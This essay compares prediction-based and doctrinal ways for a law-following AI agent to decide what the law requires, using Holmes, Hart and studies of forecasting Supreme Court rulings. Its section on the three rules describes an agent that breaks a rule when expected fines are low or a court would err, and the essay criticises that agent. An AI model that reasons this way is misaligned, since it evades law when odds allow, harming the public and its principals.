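# Predicting Court Rulings or Reasoning from Legal Doctrine: How a Law-Following AI Should Decide What the Law Requires

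## Two ways of deciding what the law requires

A law-following AI is an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions) designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

A law-following AI has to work out what the law requires before it can refuse anything, and legal theorists have disagreed for more than a century about what that involves. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defined the law as prophecies of what courts will do, a view known as the prediction theory of law. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in "Persistent Questions", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a judge who punishes someone for breaking a rule uses the rule as a guide and a justification, and that a forecast of the judge's behavior leaves this out.

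Engineers could build a law-following agent in either of two ways. One agent would estimate how a court would rule and act on that estimate. The other would use doctrinal reasoning, working from statutes, earlier decisions and accepted methods of interpretation, as a judge should, and would give reasons that someone else could check. Both agents reach the same answer when courts follow the statutes and earlier decisions. They reach different answers when a court is likely to get the law wrong, and they may also differ when the law is too unsettled to give a clear answer.

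### A scooter at the park gate

Hart often used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose a city enacts the rule "No vehicles in the park", with a fine of $100. An AI agent dispatches couriers for a pharmacy, and one of them rides a small electric scooter with a box on the back. Riding through the park would save her a few minutes, worth about $2 to the pharmacy. The agent has to decide whether to send her that way.

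The rule settles some cases at once. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book, says that a motor-car is a vehicle if anything is, and he counts the bus and the motorcycle as equally clear. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates share some features of the clear cases and lack others, so the rule does not settle whether they are banned. Hart calls this the open texture of rules and traces it to two limits on the people who write them. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their own aims stay partly unsettled. A council that bans cars has chosen peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists, but it may never have considered a child's electrically propelled toy car, and so never decided how much quiet it would give up for the child's pleasure. Someone has to make that choice when the case comes up.

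The pharmacy's scooter lies somewhere between the motorcycle and the toy. It has a motor and carries goods, and it makes almost no noise.

Some lawyers doubt that the clear cases are as clear as Hart thought. His American opponent Lon Fuller asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would cover a truck displayed there as a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller used the example to attack the idea that language alone fixes a core of settled cases. Fuller thought nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Hart also gives purpose a role, though mainly in borderline cases.

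Suppose the courier rides through, a warden stops her and the case reaches a magistrate. The outcome is who wins and what the court orders, here perhaps a $100 fine. The holding is the legal proposition that the court bases the outcome on, for example that a machine with a motor is a vehicle however quiet it is. The decision may then become a precedent, which means that later courts use its holding as a guide in cases that are alike in the relevant respects. If a higher court made the decision, lower courts in the same system must follow its holding in those cases.

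A lawyer can learn very little about a holding from the outcome alone. Hart gives the example of a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to judge which details matter, such as which hand his father used, how slowly he moved, or where he put the hat. A lawyer reading an old decision against a motorcyclist has the same problem until she reads the court's reasons, because the fine might have been for the noise, the speed or the motor. Two magistrates could even fine the pharmacy's courier for incompatible reasons, one because scooters have motors and the other because she was using the park for trade. They would then disagree about whether to fine a courier who arrived on a bicycle.

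Doctrinal reasoning about the scooter might start with the words of the rule. The machine has wheels and a motor and carries a load, so "vehicle" fits it. The next consideration is purpose. If the council wanted quiet, the scooter does little harm, but if it also wanted people to walk without watching for traffic, a silent machine is worse than a loud one. Suppose also that a higher court once upheld a fine on a moped rider and cited danger to pedestrians in its reasons. Other laws may help, though Hart warns against assuming that a word has the same meaning wherever it appears in the law, since the traffic code may define "vehicle" for purposes unrelated to parks. On these materials, the better reading is that the rule forbids the scooter. That conclusion is defensible, but a competent lawyer could argue the other side.

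### Holmes and the bad man

Holmes gave the lecture to law students at the dedication of a new building at Boston University's law school, according to *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, a centennial essay by the legal ethicist Luban (1997). He begins with the work his listeners will do. People pay lawyers, he tells them, because judges in certain cases command the force of the state, and clients want to know when they are in danger of facing it. He concludes that the object of legal study is prediction. For example, a lawyer leaves out that her client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because she foresees that the courts would act the same way whatever he wore. On this account, a fact is relevant if it makes a difference to what the court does.

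Readers remember the lecture for its "bad man". Holmes says that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else must look at it as a bad man does, "who cares only for the material consequences" that legal knowledge lets him foresee. The bad man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, and does not care whether the law forms a system of reason or follows from principles of ethics. Holmes agrees with him, and tells the students that by "the law" he means "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing grander. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors have since used the bad man in their proposal that AI agents act on predicted rulings.

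Holmes gives two arguments for looking at law this way. One is that law shares many terms with morals, such as duty, malice and negligence, and people slip from the legal sense to the moral one without noticing. He uses the bad man to prevent this confusion. To the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that certain conduct will bring imprisonment or a compulsory payment, and a fine is hard to tell from a tax of the same amount. The duty to keep a contract is ordinarily a prediction that whoever breaks it must pay damages, "and nothing else". Holmes sets criminal law aside and grants that a court order backed by prison creates a duty in an intelligible sense. He also asks his audience not to take his account as cynicism, since he is isolating the law in order to study it.

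Holmes also argues that court decisions rest on judgments about which of several competing policies matters more, and that judges often make these judgments without being aware of it. Courts write in the language of logic, but any conclusion can be given a logical form. If he is right, anyone who wants to know what a court will do has to look beyond the reasons in its opinions.

In Holmes's account, prediction uses the same materials that doctrinal reasoning starts from: six hundred years of case reports, treatises and statutes. When he says in the lecture that the future belongs to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", he is discussing whether rules achieve their ends, not how to forecast cases. His main question there is whether punishment deters crime.

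Luban argues that the bad man Holmes uses does not fit Holmes's own definition. A person who cares only about material consequences would ask whether he will be caught before asking what a judge would do. Holmes's bad man never asks whether he will be caught. He wants to know what a court would decide if his conduct came before it, and he is then ready to obey or pay, whichever is cheaper. Luban calls him a tame and rather law-abiding calculator, and doubts that Holmes noticed the difference. The two kinds of client need different advice, and AI agents modeled on them would behave quite differently.

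### Three rules for the scooter

Let g be the gain from crossing the park, q the chance that the crossing ends in court, p the chance that the court would then rule against the courier, and S the penalty. Suppose g is $2 and S is $100. The agent at the gate could use any of three rules.

Under the sanction rule, the agent sends the courier through if g is greater than q × p × S. Suppose one crossing in a hundred leads to court and the magistrate would fine a scooter rider seven times in ten. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.7 × $100, or 70 cents, which is less than $2, so she goes. A delivery van would go too, because even if conviction were certain, the expected penalty would be only $1. With the same fine and the same chance of conviction, the rule would keep the scooter out only if more than one crossing in 35 ended in court. The sanction rule can also be too strict. If an overzealous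 warden took half of all people with prams to court, and the magistrate fined one in twenty of them, the expected penalty would be $2.50, and the agent would turn back an errand with a pram that hardly anyone believes is illegal.

Real enforcement rates can be as low as the one in the invented example. Luban observes that a tax lawyer who took the bad man as her model would answer a question about liability by explaining the odds of an audit. In 1997 he put the odds of a random audit at two percent, and the share of workplaces inspected for safety each year at under four percent. He objects that the sanction rule confuses advice about how to comply with advice about how to evade. He also argues that the rule defeats itself, because if every lawyer advised every client this way, the authorities would toughen both the rules and their enforcement. A single dispatching agent that sends hundreds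 of scooters a day through the same gate could bring the warden there sooner than many lawyers giving such advice would.

Under the predicted-ruling rule, the agent sends the courier if p is below some threshold t, regardless of the chance of being caught or the size of the fine. If t is 0.5 and p is 0.7 for the scooter, the scooter stays out. The van also stays out, and the pram goes in. This rule is similar to how Holmes's client reasons, but stricter. The client treats the matter as if it were sure to reach court, compares the $2 gain with an expected fine of $70, and also stays out. For a delivery worth $80, he would cross and risk the fine, but an agent following the predicted-ruling rule would still refuse.

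Holmes does not supply the threshold t, but a natural way to derive it is to compare two mistakes. Let H be the harm of sending the courier when the crossing is unlawful, and R the harm of holding her back when it is lawful. Sending her is better when p × H is less than (1 − p) × R, or when p is below R / (R + H). If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is one half. If an unlawful crossing is four times as bad as a needless refusal, t is one fifth, and the agent refuses anything with more than a 20 percent chance of losing. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgment about how bad it is to break the law, which a forecast cannot provide. It also requires a p that matches the real frequency of losses, and whether it does is an empirical question.

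The rule must also name a court. Suppose the magistrate fines scooter riders 70 percent of the time, every rider appeals, and the appeal court sets aside four fines in five. The chance of losing in the end is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percent. With a threshold of one half, the agent keeps the courier out if it forecasts the magistrate's ruling and lets her through if it forecasts the outcome after appeal. In *Persistent Questions*, Hart reports a quick objection to the prediction theory, that law cannot simply be what courts will do, since it takes a law to make a court. Before the agent can forecast the right body, it has to know which people count as a court with power over this park, and that is a question about rules. A predictor may answer that it can find the courts by watching whose orders the sheriff carries out. Luban thinks a predictor that consistently used force to identify the courts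 would have to forecast nearly everybody, which is more than it wants to do, because sheriffs ignore some orders and depend on the cooperation of ordinary citizens.

Under the doctrinal rule, the agent sends the courier if the best reading of the law permits the crossing. On the reasoning given earlier it does not, so she stays out. Suppose the agent is 60 percent confident in that reading. This figure measures how good the legal argument is, while p measures what a particular magistrate will probably do, which may depend on habits that are irrelevant to the argument. The table varies the facts so that the two figures differ, keeping the gain at $2, the fine at $100 and the threshold at one half.

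| Facts | q | p | Best reading | Sanction rule | Predicted-ruling rule | Doctrinal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier rides the scooter | 0.01 | 0.7 | forbids | go ($0.70) | stay out | stay out |
| Same, with a warden at the gate | 0.5 | 0.7 | forbids | stay out ($35) | stay out | stay out |
| Same as the first row, but the magistrate dismisses most park cases to clear the list | 0.01 | 0.1 | forbids | go ($0.10) | go | stay out |
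| Courier switches off the motor and pushes; the magistrate fines nearly every courier | 0.01 | 0.9 | permits | go ($0.90) | stay out | go |

When the magistrate is impatient, the predicted-ruling agent sends the courier into a park that the law, on its best reading, closes to her. When the magistrate dislikes couriers, the agent turns her away from a path she has a right to walk. A defender of Holmes would reject both descriptions and ask what it means to say that the law forbids her to enter the park if the only court that will ever hear the matter will not fine her.

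### Hart's objections

Hart calls claims like the prediction theory great exaggerations of truths that lawyers had neglected. His objections are about what the exaggeration hides.

While deciding the scooter case, the magistrate may well ask what the law is, and she cannot answer by forecasting her own decision. In Luban's account, her forecast could not be wrong, since reaching an answer would make it right. The objection predates Hart's work; Luban finds it in a 1937 article by Felix Cohen, and says he used it in four publications before he came to think that it does not work against Holmes.

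One defense of Holmes is that he was speaking to people who would advise clients, and had no theory of judging in mind. The opening of the lecture supports this, since it discusses keeping people out of court and men who want to use the law as the instrument of their business. Luban cites Yosal Rogat, who wrote in the 1960s that the remarks about prediction did not extend to the function of judges. On this reading, lawyers predict rulings and judges decide cases, so their methods don't conflict. But Holmes phrases his sentence about what he means by "the law" as a definition, which counts against this reading. In *Holmes versus Hart* (2000), a chapter in a volume on the lecture edited by Steven Burton, Stephen Perry counts six distinctly theoretical propositions in the lecture. The first is that law is properly characterized in terms of prediction.

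Luban takes the other way. He argues that judges must be prophesying too, since Holmes describes the law reports as full of prophecies and judges wrote them. Judges forecast where the law is going, meaning how later judges will treat the question, and they can be mistaken. Luban points to a passage where Holmes complains that the highest courts have floundered on basic concepts. Rodes (1997), in *Non-Representational Jurisprudence*, finds an inconsistency here, since Holmes first defines law as a prediction of what courts do and then seems to fault courts for getting it wrong. Luban's reading removes the inconsistency, but he concludes that the theory so understood is morally wrong, because a judge who decides by backing the direction in which the law is moving has stopped asking whether that direction is good.

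An AI agent at the park gate can justify prediction by the advice reading. Like a lawyer advising a client, it can forecast a magistrate's ruling without circularity. But the magistrate is settling the question by other means, so prediction cannot be everyone's method. If she began consulting the agent's forecasts before ruling, the agent would partly be predicting the influence of its own forecasts. Those forecasts would then be "self-fulfilling prophecies," Luban's phrase for judge-made law under the naive version of the theory.

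Hart's second objection concerns the difference between a rule and a regularity. Everyone in a town may go to the cinema each week, but it does not follow that anyone ought to. In the England he was describing, by contrast, there was a rule that a man must bare his head in church. People rebuked a man who kept his hat on, but not one who skipped the film. Hart accepts that such reactions are predictable and that this matters, but he says the predictive account leaves out people's reason for the rebuke, which is that the man has broken the rule. Similarly, a judge who fines someone does not regard the rule as a statement that she and her colleagues are likely to impose fines, though a spectator might.

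In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart introduces the term "internal point of view" for treating a rule as a standard that guides and justifies conduct. He illustrates it with a traffic light. An observer who has watched a junction for some time can predict that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, much as one predicts rain from clouds, but the drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, takes the sentence about the judge and the rule to be Hart's answer to every theory that reduces law to prediction.

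A defender of Holmes can accept all of this as a description of judges and drivers and still advise a client to think like a spectator, because the client wants to know what will happen to him, whether the judge treats the rule as a reason or a habit. That is a reasonable reply, but a spectator who ignores the judge's reasons will predict badly, as two of Luban's criticisms of Holmes show. First, a bad man who wants to avoid paying damages for negligence has to know what courts regard as careless, and for that he must understand carelessness much as decent people do. Second, courts do not treat a fine as a tax. They award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant, and some of the best-known awards took away exactly the surplus that a company had hoped to keep by paying instead of obeying. Anyone who watched courts closely enough to predict them would find that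 they hold the internal point of view.

The reply cannot show that everyone is asking the bad man's question. Rodes objects that the bad man's standpoint leaves out the many clients who wish to abide by the law. Hart had made the same complaint in *The Concept of Law* on behalf of the "puzzled man," who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. A law-following AI is by definition in the puzzled man's position. Learning that the magistrate dismisses most park cases before lunch answers the bad man's question, but it doesn't tell the puzzled man what the law requires.

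The third objection answers the defender's question about what it could mean for the law to forbid a crossing that no court will punish. Hart imagines a game whose players at first keep their own score and later appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer applies the same scoring rule the players did, and he can misapply it even if nobody has the power to correct him. Hart thinks that treating the score as simply whatever the scorer says confuses finality with being right. If the score were whatever he chose to announce, the players would have no rule to follow and could only guess his next announcement. Hart called that game "scorer's discretion". Shiner, in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, stresses how limited the claim is. Hart grants that judges have discretion and denies only that it turns the work of courts into that game. On this view, the magistrate who dismisses the scooter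 case to clear her list has misapplied the rule, which still forbids scooters even though her ruling stands.

One good reply to this objection is that a high court's wrong decision can become a precedent that other courts must follow, and after a while the mistake is the law. A cricket scorer's wrong decision does not change how scorers count in the next match. The objection is therefore much weaker against forecasts of a court whose rulings bind others than against forecasts of one magistrate. It still has some force, because even a supreme court can later overrule itself and describe the earlier case as wrongly decided.

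The other reply uses Hart's own theory to defend prediction. In the zone of open texture, Hart says, whoever decides makes something like a choice between open alternatives. If the scooter lies in that zone, the law has no answer yet for a court to get wrong. An agent that announces "the best reading" of the rule then makes a choice it has no authority to make, while an agent that forecasts the court at least defers to the body that has the authority. This seems to be the best argument for prediction, and it applies in the cases where an agent most needs help. How many cases it covers depends on how wide the zone is. Fuller thinks purpose bears on every case, so he would expect the aim of the rule to settle much of what its words leave open. Hart himself does not think the choice has to be arbitrary, since the person deciding must point to resemblances that she can defend as legally relevant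 and close enough. An agent can look for those resemblances as well as a magistrate can, but finding them does not settle the question for anyone else.

### Conforming and following

Much of this argument conflates what an agent does with why it does it. Joseph Raz distinguishes the two in *Practical Reason and Norms*. An agent conforms to a reason by doing what it is a reason to do, whatever the agent's motive, and complies with it by doing so for that reason. Officials and companies use "compliance" for both, so "following" is a clearer word for what Raz meant by complying. A courier who keeps out of the park because the road is quicker conforms to the rule, but she follows it only if she keeps out because the rule excludes her.

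An agent that uses the sanction rule conforms when the warden is at the gate and stops when he goes home, so it never follows the rule. The doctrinal rule makes following possible but doesn't guarantee it, because how an agent finds out what the law requires is separate from why it then acts. An agent might carefully work out the best reading and then obey it only because its developer will switch it off otherwise, in which case the law is still not its reason.

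An agent that forecasts courts need not share the bad man's motives. Luban argues that the prediction theory is logically independent of the advice to think like a bad man. Someone could believe that the law is nothing more than what courts will do, and also believe in a moral obligation to obey it in spirit as well as in letter. An agent with both beliefs would forecast the magistrate's ruling and then keep the courier out because it believed the law required it.

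How much this matters depends on what people want from a law-following AI. Raz thought that people ordinarily need only conform to a reason, meaning they do what it supports, whatever their motive. Someone with a reason to keep off the grass has done nothing wrong if she keeps off it by accident. If the same holds for machines, the predicted-ruling rule should be judged by how often forecasts match the law and by what goes wrong when they don't. The argument for wanting more is that conformity for some other reason lasts only as long as that reason does. Someone who keeps off the grass only because a warden is watching may walk on it when the warden's shift ends.

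An agent can use a predicted ruling as evidence of what the law requires, like a careful lawyer's opinion, or as a substitute for the law. The two uses are hard to tell apart when courts decide well. They lead to different decisions when the agent learns that the ruling it predicts will be a mistake, for instance because the magistrate is in a hurry to get to lunch. An agent that uses predictions as evidence will then disregard this one and keep the courier on the road, while an agent that uses them as a substitute for the law will send the courier through the gate.

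## Forecasting the United States Supreme Court

An agent that acts on predicted rulings depends on its estimate of p, the chance that the court will rule against it. Researchers have to test whether anyone can estimate p well, and the US Supreme Court is a convenient place to do so. All nine justices hear nearly every case. The Court's year, called a Term, opens in October and is numbered by the year it opens. Most rulings are out by early July. Thousands of losing parties ask the Court each year to review a lower court's decision. The justices now take about sixty of these cases, and in nearly all of them they either affirm the ruling below or reverse it. A forecaster can predict "affirm" or "reverse" for each case and find out within months whether the prediction was right.

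### Six facts about each case

For the 2002 Term, two political scientists and two law professors tested a statistical model against legal experts in predicting the Court's decisions. They published a long account of the contest, *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), and a shorter one, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

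The model used six facts about each case, all available before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers. They were the circuit (regional federal appeals court) the case came from, the case's issue area, the type of petitioner (the side that lost in the lower court and asked for review), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

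The researchers fitted classification trees to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. A classification tree is a sequence of simple questions about a case, chosen because the answers sorted past cases well, with a forecast at the end of each branch. Two trees estimated whether the Court would rule unanimously in a liberal or a conservative direction. If those two did not produce a forecast, nine more trees predicted each justice's vote, and the majority of the predicted votes became the forecast for the case.

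The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor first sorted cases by the direction of the lower court's ruling, and if that ruling was liberal, it forecast that she would vote to reverse. In 2003 the Court decided two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, *Grutter v. Bollinger* about the law school and *Gratz v. Bollinger* about undergraduates. The model's six facts were the same in both cases, so it had to forecast the same vote. O'Connor voted against the undergraduate scheme, as forecast, but voted to uphold the law school's. She thought it mattered legally that the law school read each application as a whole while the undergraduate office added a fixed number of points for race, a difference that none of the six facts covered.

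Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a justice. Each forecast cases in his or her own field, could read anything, and did not confer with others assigned to the same case. They got 59.1 percent of their 171 forecasts of case outcomes right, while the model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75 percent. Using the experts' majority view on each case, and excluding the seven cases without a majority, raised their accuracy to 65.6 percent.

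The model and the experts predicted individual votes about equally well, with 66.7 percent and 67.9 percent correct. The experts did best on the justices at the ideological extremes and worst on O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case, so their mistakes on votes led them to get more outcomes wrong than the model did.

Martin and colleagues caution that one Term is a small test. A programming error corrupted the forecasts the team first posted online, and the published figures use the corrected ones.

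The experts did much better than the model on cases about judicial power, which mostly concern court procedure and jurisdiction. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court decided whether a statute that let workers sue in state court also stopped the employer from moving the suit to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast a unanimous affirmance, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on statutory text and precedent, which only the experts could read.

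### The score for always guessing "reverse"

Judging an accuracy figure like 75 percent requires a baseline, the score of a rule that ignores the facts of the case. If the Court reverses two thirds of the rulings it reviews, a forecaster who predicts reversal in all 60 cases of a Term will be right about 40 times, or 67 percent. A model that scores 70 percent gets 42 right, so what it has learned about law and judges adds only two correct predictions.

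The Court reverses so often because it chooses its cases, and the justices seldom take one if they think the lower court ruled correctly. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, put the reversal rate at 63 percent over the 35 Terms before their study. At that rate, always guessing "reverse" would be right in about 43 of 68 cases. The tree model got 51 right, well above that, but the individual experts did worse than the guess, at 59 percent.

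But the reversal rate changes from year to year. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) counts 41 reversals in 56 cases for the 2024 Term, or 73 percent. At that rate, always guessing reversal would get 50 of 68 cases right, one fewer than the trees. A forecasting score for one Term therefore means little without that Term's reversal rate.

Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would work for any year and any set of justices. They used a random forest, which fits many decision trees to different random samples of the data and averages their forecasts. For each Term from 1816 on, they trained the forest only on earlier Terms, forecast every vote, and then added that Term's results to the training data. Across nearly two centuries, the model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9 percent of the justices' votes.

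"Always reverse" is a poor baseline over two centuries, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history. Katz and colleagues instead used a rule that guesses whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten Terms. It is right on 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes. The forest beats it by 2.7 points on cases, or about 750 more correct forecasts, fewer than four a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forest, because the researchers chose the ten-Term window with hindsight to make the baseline as strong as possible. Over the last century alone, the margin was nearly five points. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the forest lost ground against both the ten-Term rule and "always reverse".

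### A language model trained on the documents

The older models relied on facts that researchers had coded by hand, which takes a team months for every Term. Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, instead collected the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcripts for about a thousand cases since 2010. He prompted large language models to extract features from these documents, such as the legal stakes of each side's position and how often each justice questioned or interrupted each lawyer. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, training it further on examples of one task: estimating the probability that a given justice would vote to reverse in a given case.

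To turn nine vote probabilities into a forecast, Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times and counted how often a majority voted to reverse. The simulation has to allow for justices voting together. If nine justices each had a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse and decided independently, a majority would reverse 73 percent of the time, but if they always voted the same way, the figure would be 60 percent. He used earlier data to estimate how much the justices' votes depend on one another.

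A forecast has to come from material that existed before the decision, so he trained on the 2010 to 2023 Terms and tested on the 2024 Term instead of testing on a random sample of cases. Cases in the same Term share political conditions and moods among the justices, which a model trained on some of a Term's cases could use to predict the rest. He also left out the date of each decision, since the time a case takes is a clue to how divided the Court is. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test Term opened, so the base model cannot have learned the rulings either. The extraction step is a possible gap, because if any of the language models that summarized the documents was trained after mid-2025, its summaries could reflect how a case ended.

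Stiglitz also reran the older models on the 2024 Term, so all the methods can be compared with the same baseline. The crowd in the last row is FantasySCOTUS, an online league where people forecast the justices' votes.

| Forecast for the 2024 Term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact trees of Martin and colleagues, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues, retrained | 68% | 75% |
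| The same forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |

Neither of the older models predicts case outcomes better than a baseline of "always reverse" when it has to forecast at the time of argument. Stiglitz's full model gets 46 of 56 cases right, five more than the baseline. All of that gain comes from the nine cases in which it forecast an affirmance, seven of them correctly. Guessing those nine cases by coin flip would get at least seven right about one time in eleven. The result is promising, but it doesn't rule out luck, and Stiglitz urges caution about the small number of cases. He has been publishing forecasts for the 2025 Term as a further test.

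The model missed eight of the Term's 15 affirmances. It correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances and neither of the two decided 5–4. Stiglitz thinks it predicts "reverse" by default when the documents only weakly indicate the outcome, which is a sensible way to maximize accuracy.

### Calibration in practice

A forecast of 51 percent and a forecast of 99 percent count equally toward accuracy if both favor the correct outcome. The agent at the park gate compares p with a threshold, so it needs well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that outcomes given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

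Stiglitz checked this by sorting the vote forecasts into ten groups by their stated probability of a vote to reverse, from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent. He then compared the stated probability in each group with the share of votes that were to reverse. The average gap, weighted by group size, was about six points. So when the model put the chance of a vote to reverse at 70 percent, the true frequency was probably about 64 to 76 percent.

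He also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a reversal as 1 and an affirmance as 0. Lower scores are better. His model scores 0.17 on votes, and he compares this with the 0.35 that a forecaster would score by being certain of reversal every time. That baseline is easy to beat. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65 percent chance of being a vote to reverse, the actual rate that Term, would score 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The model still improves on that score, but by much less.

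The evidence for whole cases is thinner, because 56 cases are too few to divide into ten groups. With three groups, the average gap between forecast and actual reversal rates was nine points. The model forecast a 65 percent chance of reversal on average, and the Court reversed 73 percent of the time. Stiglitz reports that the model was right in every case where it gave an outcome at least a 75 percent chance. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many outcomes an 80 percent chance should be wrong about one time in five, so either the model's forecasts were too cautious in those cases or there were too few such cases for an error to appear.

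### Chatbots and the crowd

Other researchers ask a general-purpose language model how a case will come out, without training it for the task. Amit Haim and co-authors did this in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026). According to Stiglitz, their models got between 76 and 82 percent of cases right for the 2023 Term, slightly below the human crowd that year. That Term ended in the summer of 2024, so the training data of a later model may include the rulings, and its correct answers could reflect recall rather than forecasting.

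*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington 2026) avoided most of that problem by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 Term. All four were released before that Term opened, and newer models have since replaced them. Stillwell and Harrington found some of the forecasts surprisingly accurate but concluded that the standard measures overstated how well the models predict. Much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the particular case.

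Forecasting votes by ideological alignment can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model forecasts that in every dispute between a company and a regulator, the six conservative justices will vote for the company and the three liberals against it. If the Court rules unanimously for the company, the model gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right, but it misses the most important thing about the case, which is that liberal and conservative justices agreed on the law. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models made this kind of error, forecasting too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds.

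Human forecasters have done at least as well as the machines for most of this history. Josh Blackman, who co-wrote the random forest study, started the prediction league FantasySCOTUS in 2009. A separate study by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, used more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 participants. Blackman recalls in *Justice Alito*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the league's best players predicted up to 85 percent of cases correctly.

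In the 2024 Term, the crowd predicted votes more accurately than Stiglitz's model but case outcomes less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, since players can read commentary and change their forecasts until just before the ruling, while the model's forecasts were fixed when argument ended.

Blackman now runs the league mostly as a novelty. He writes that AI "has completely obliterated all of our work", and that new appointments have made the Court more predictable. In *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*, Nielson (2026) thought the Court had decided almost every case in the 2025 Term as most observers expected, especially after argument. If they are right, a good score in a recent Term is partly due to the justices being predictable and would not carry over to a less predictable Court.

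### Which inputs a judge could cite

If an agent refuses an instruction because of a forecast, its principal may want a legal reason for the refusal. Whether the forecast can provide one depends on what it was based on.

| Input | Used by | Could an opinion give it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit the case came from | all three models | No |
| Liberal or conservative direction of the ruling below | Martin and colleagues, Katz and colleagues | No |
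| Type of petitioner and respondent | Martin and colleagues, Katz and colleagues | Only if the law gives that party a special status, as with a state's immunity from suit |
| A justice's past rate of reversing or dissenting | Katz and colleagues | No |
| Time between argument and decision | Katz and colleagues | No |
| Issue area | all three models | It identifies which law applies, but not who should win |
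| Claim that a law or practice is unconstitutional | Martin and colleagues | Yes, as the question to be answered |
| How often each justice questions or interrupts each side | Stiglitz | No |
| Legal arguments in the briefs and in the ruling below | Stiglitz | Yes |

Martin and colleagues describe the six inputs of their model as "indifferent to law". Between 64 and 76 percent of the experts in their contest rated each of three of these inputs (the circuit, the petitioner's identity and the respondent's identity) as unimportant to their forecasts. The experts relied heavily on earlier Supreme Court opinions, but about two thirds also rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important.

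An input that no judge would cite can still carry information about the law. On one branch of O'Connor's tree, she tended to affirm conservative rulings from the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. Martin and colleagues warn against reading this as a cause, and suspect that it reflects how the Court picks its cases. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which correlates with the outcome in the data but has no legal bearing on it. A shortcut works until the process that produced it changes. If the Court began choosing different cases from the Second Circuit, the branch would still make the same prediction.

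Questions at oral argument are harder to classify. Someone must reduce them to counts and directions before a model can use them, and no opinion would mention that the losing lawyer faced more questions. Yet a justice often presses a lawyer because she finds a legal argument weak, so the count reflects some legal judgment. It also predicts outcomes well. Stiglitz cites Chief Justice Roberts's study of 28 cases, in which the side that received more questions lost 86 percent of the time.

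When Stiglitz removed the oral argument data and retrained his model, it predicted 40 cases correctly instead of 46, one fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have. Its accuracy fell by ten points or more for Gorsuch, Sotomayor and Jackson but hardly changed for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. But argument data can also mislead. Legalytics, a newsletter that tested argument signals on 56 signed decisions from the 2025 Term, reports that the justices' questions may indicate the winner but not the coalition, or may point to the wrong side.

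In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court held that a law against making false statements to a federal banking agency does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Stiglitz's model had forecast that Thomas and Alito would vote to uphold the conviction, probably, he suggests, because they are generally skeptical of criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, and he thinks their commitment to the words of the statute may have outweighed that skepticism. A lawyer who had read the statute and knew how those two justices interpret statutes would have had a good chance of predicting their votes.

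### What an agent could do with the forecast

Suppose an appeals court has ruled that companies need a permit for a certain kind of delivery drone. The drone company plans to ask the Supreme Court for review, and its managers ask their AI agent whether it will schedule flights without a permit in the meantime. The agent learns from a model that the Court reverses 73 percent of the cases it decides. This figure is nearly useless here because it covers only the cases the justices agree to hear. If 6,000 parties ask for review and the Court takes 60, the chance that it will hear this case and reverse is about 0.01 × 0.73, or 0.7 percent. The company's lawyers might be able to show that this case is far more likely than most to be heard, but that would take a separate forecast.

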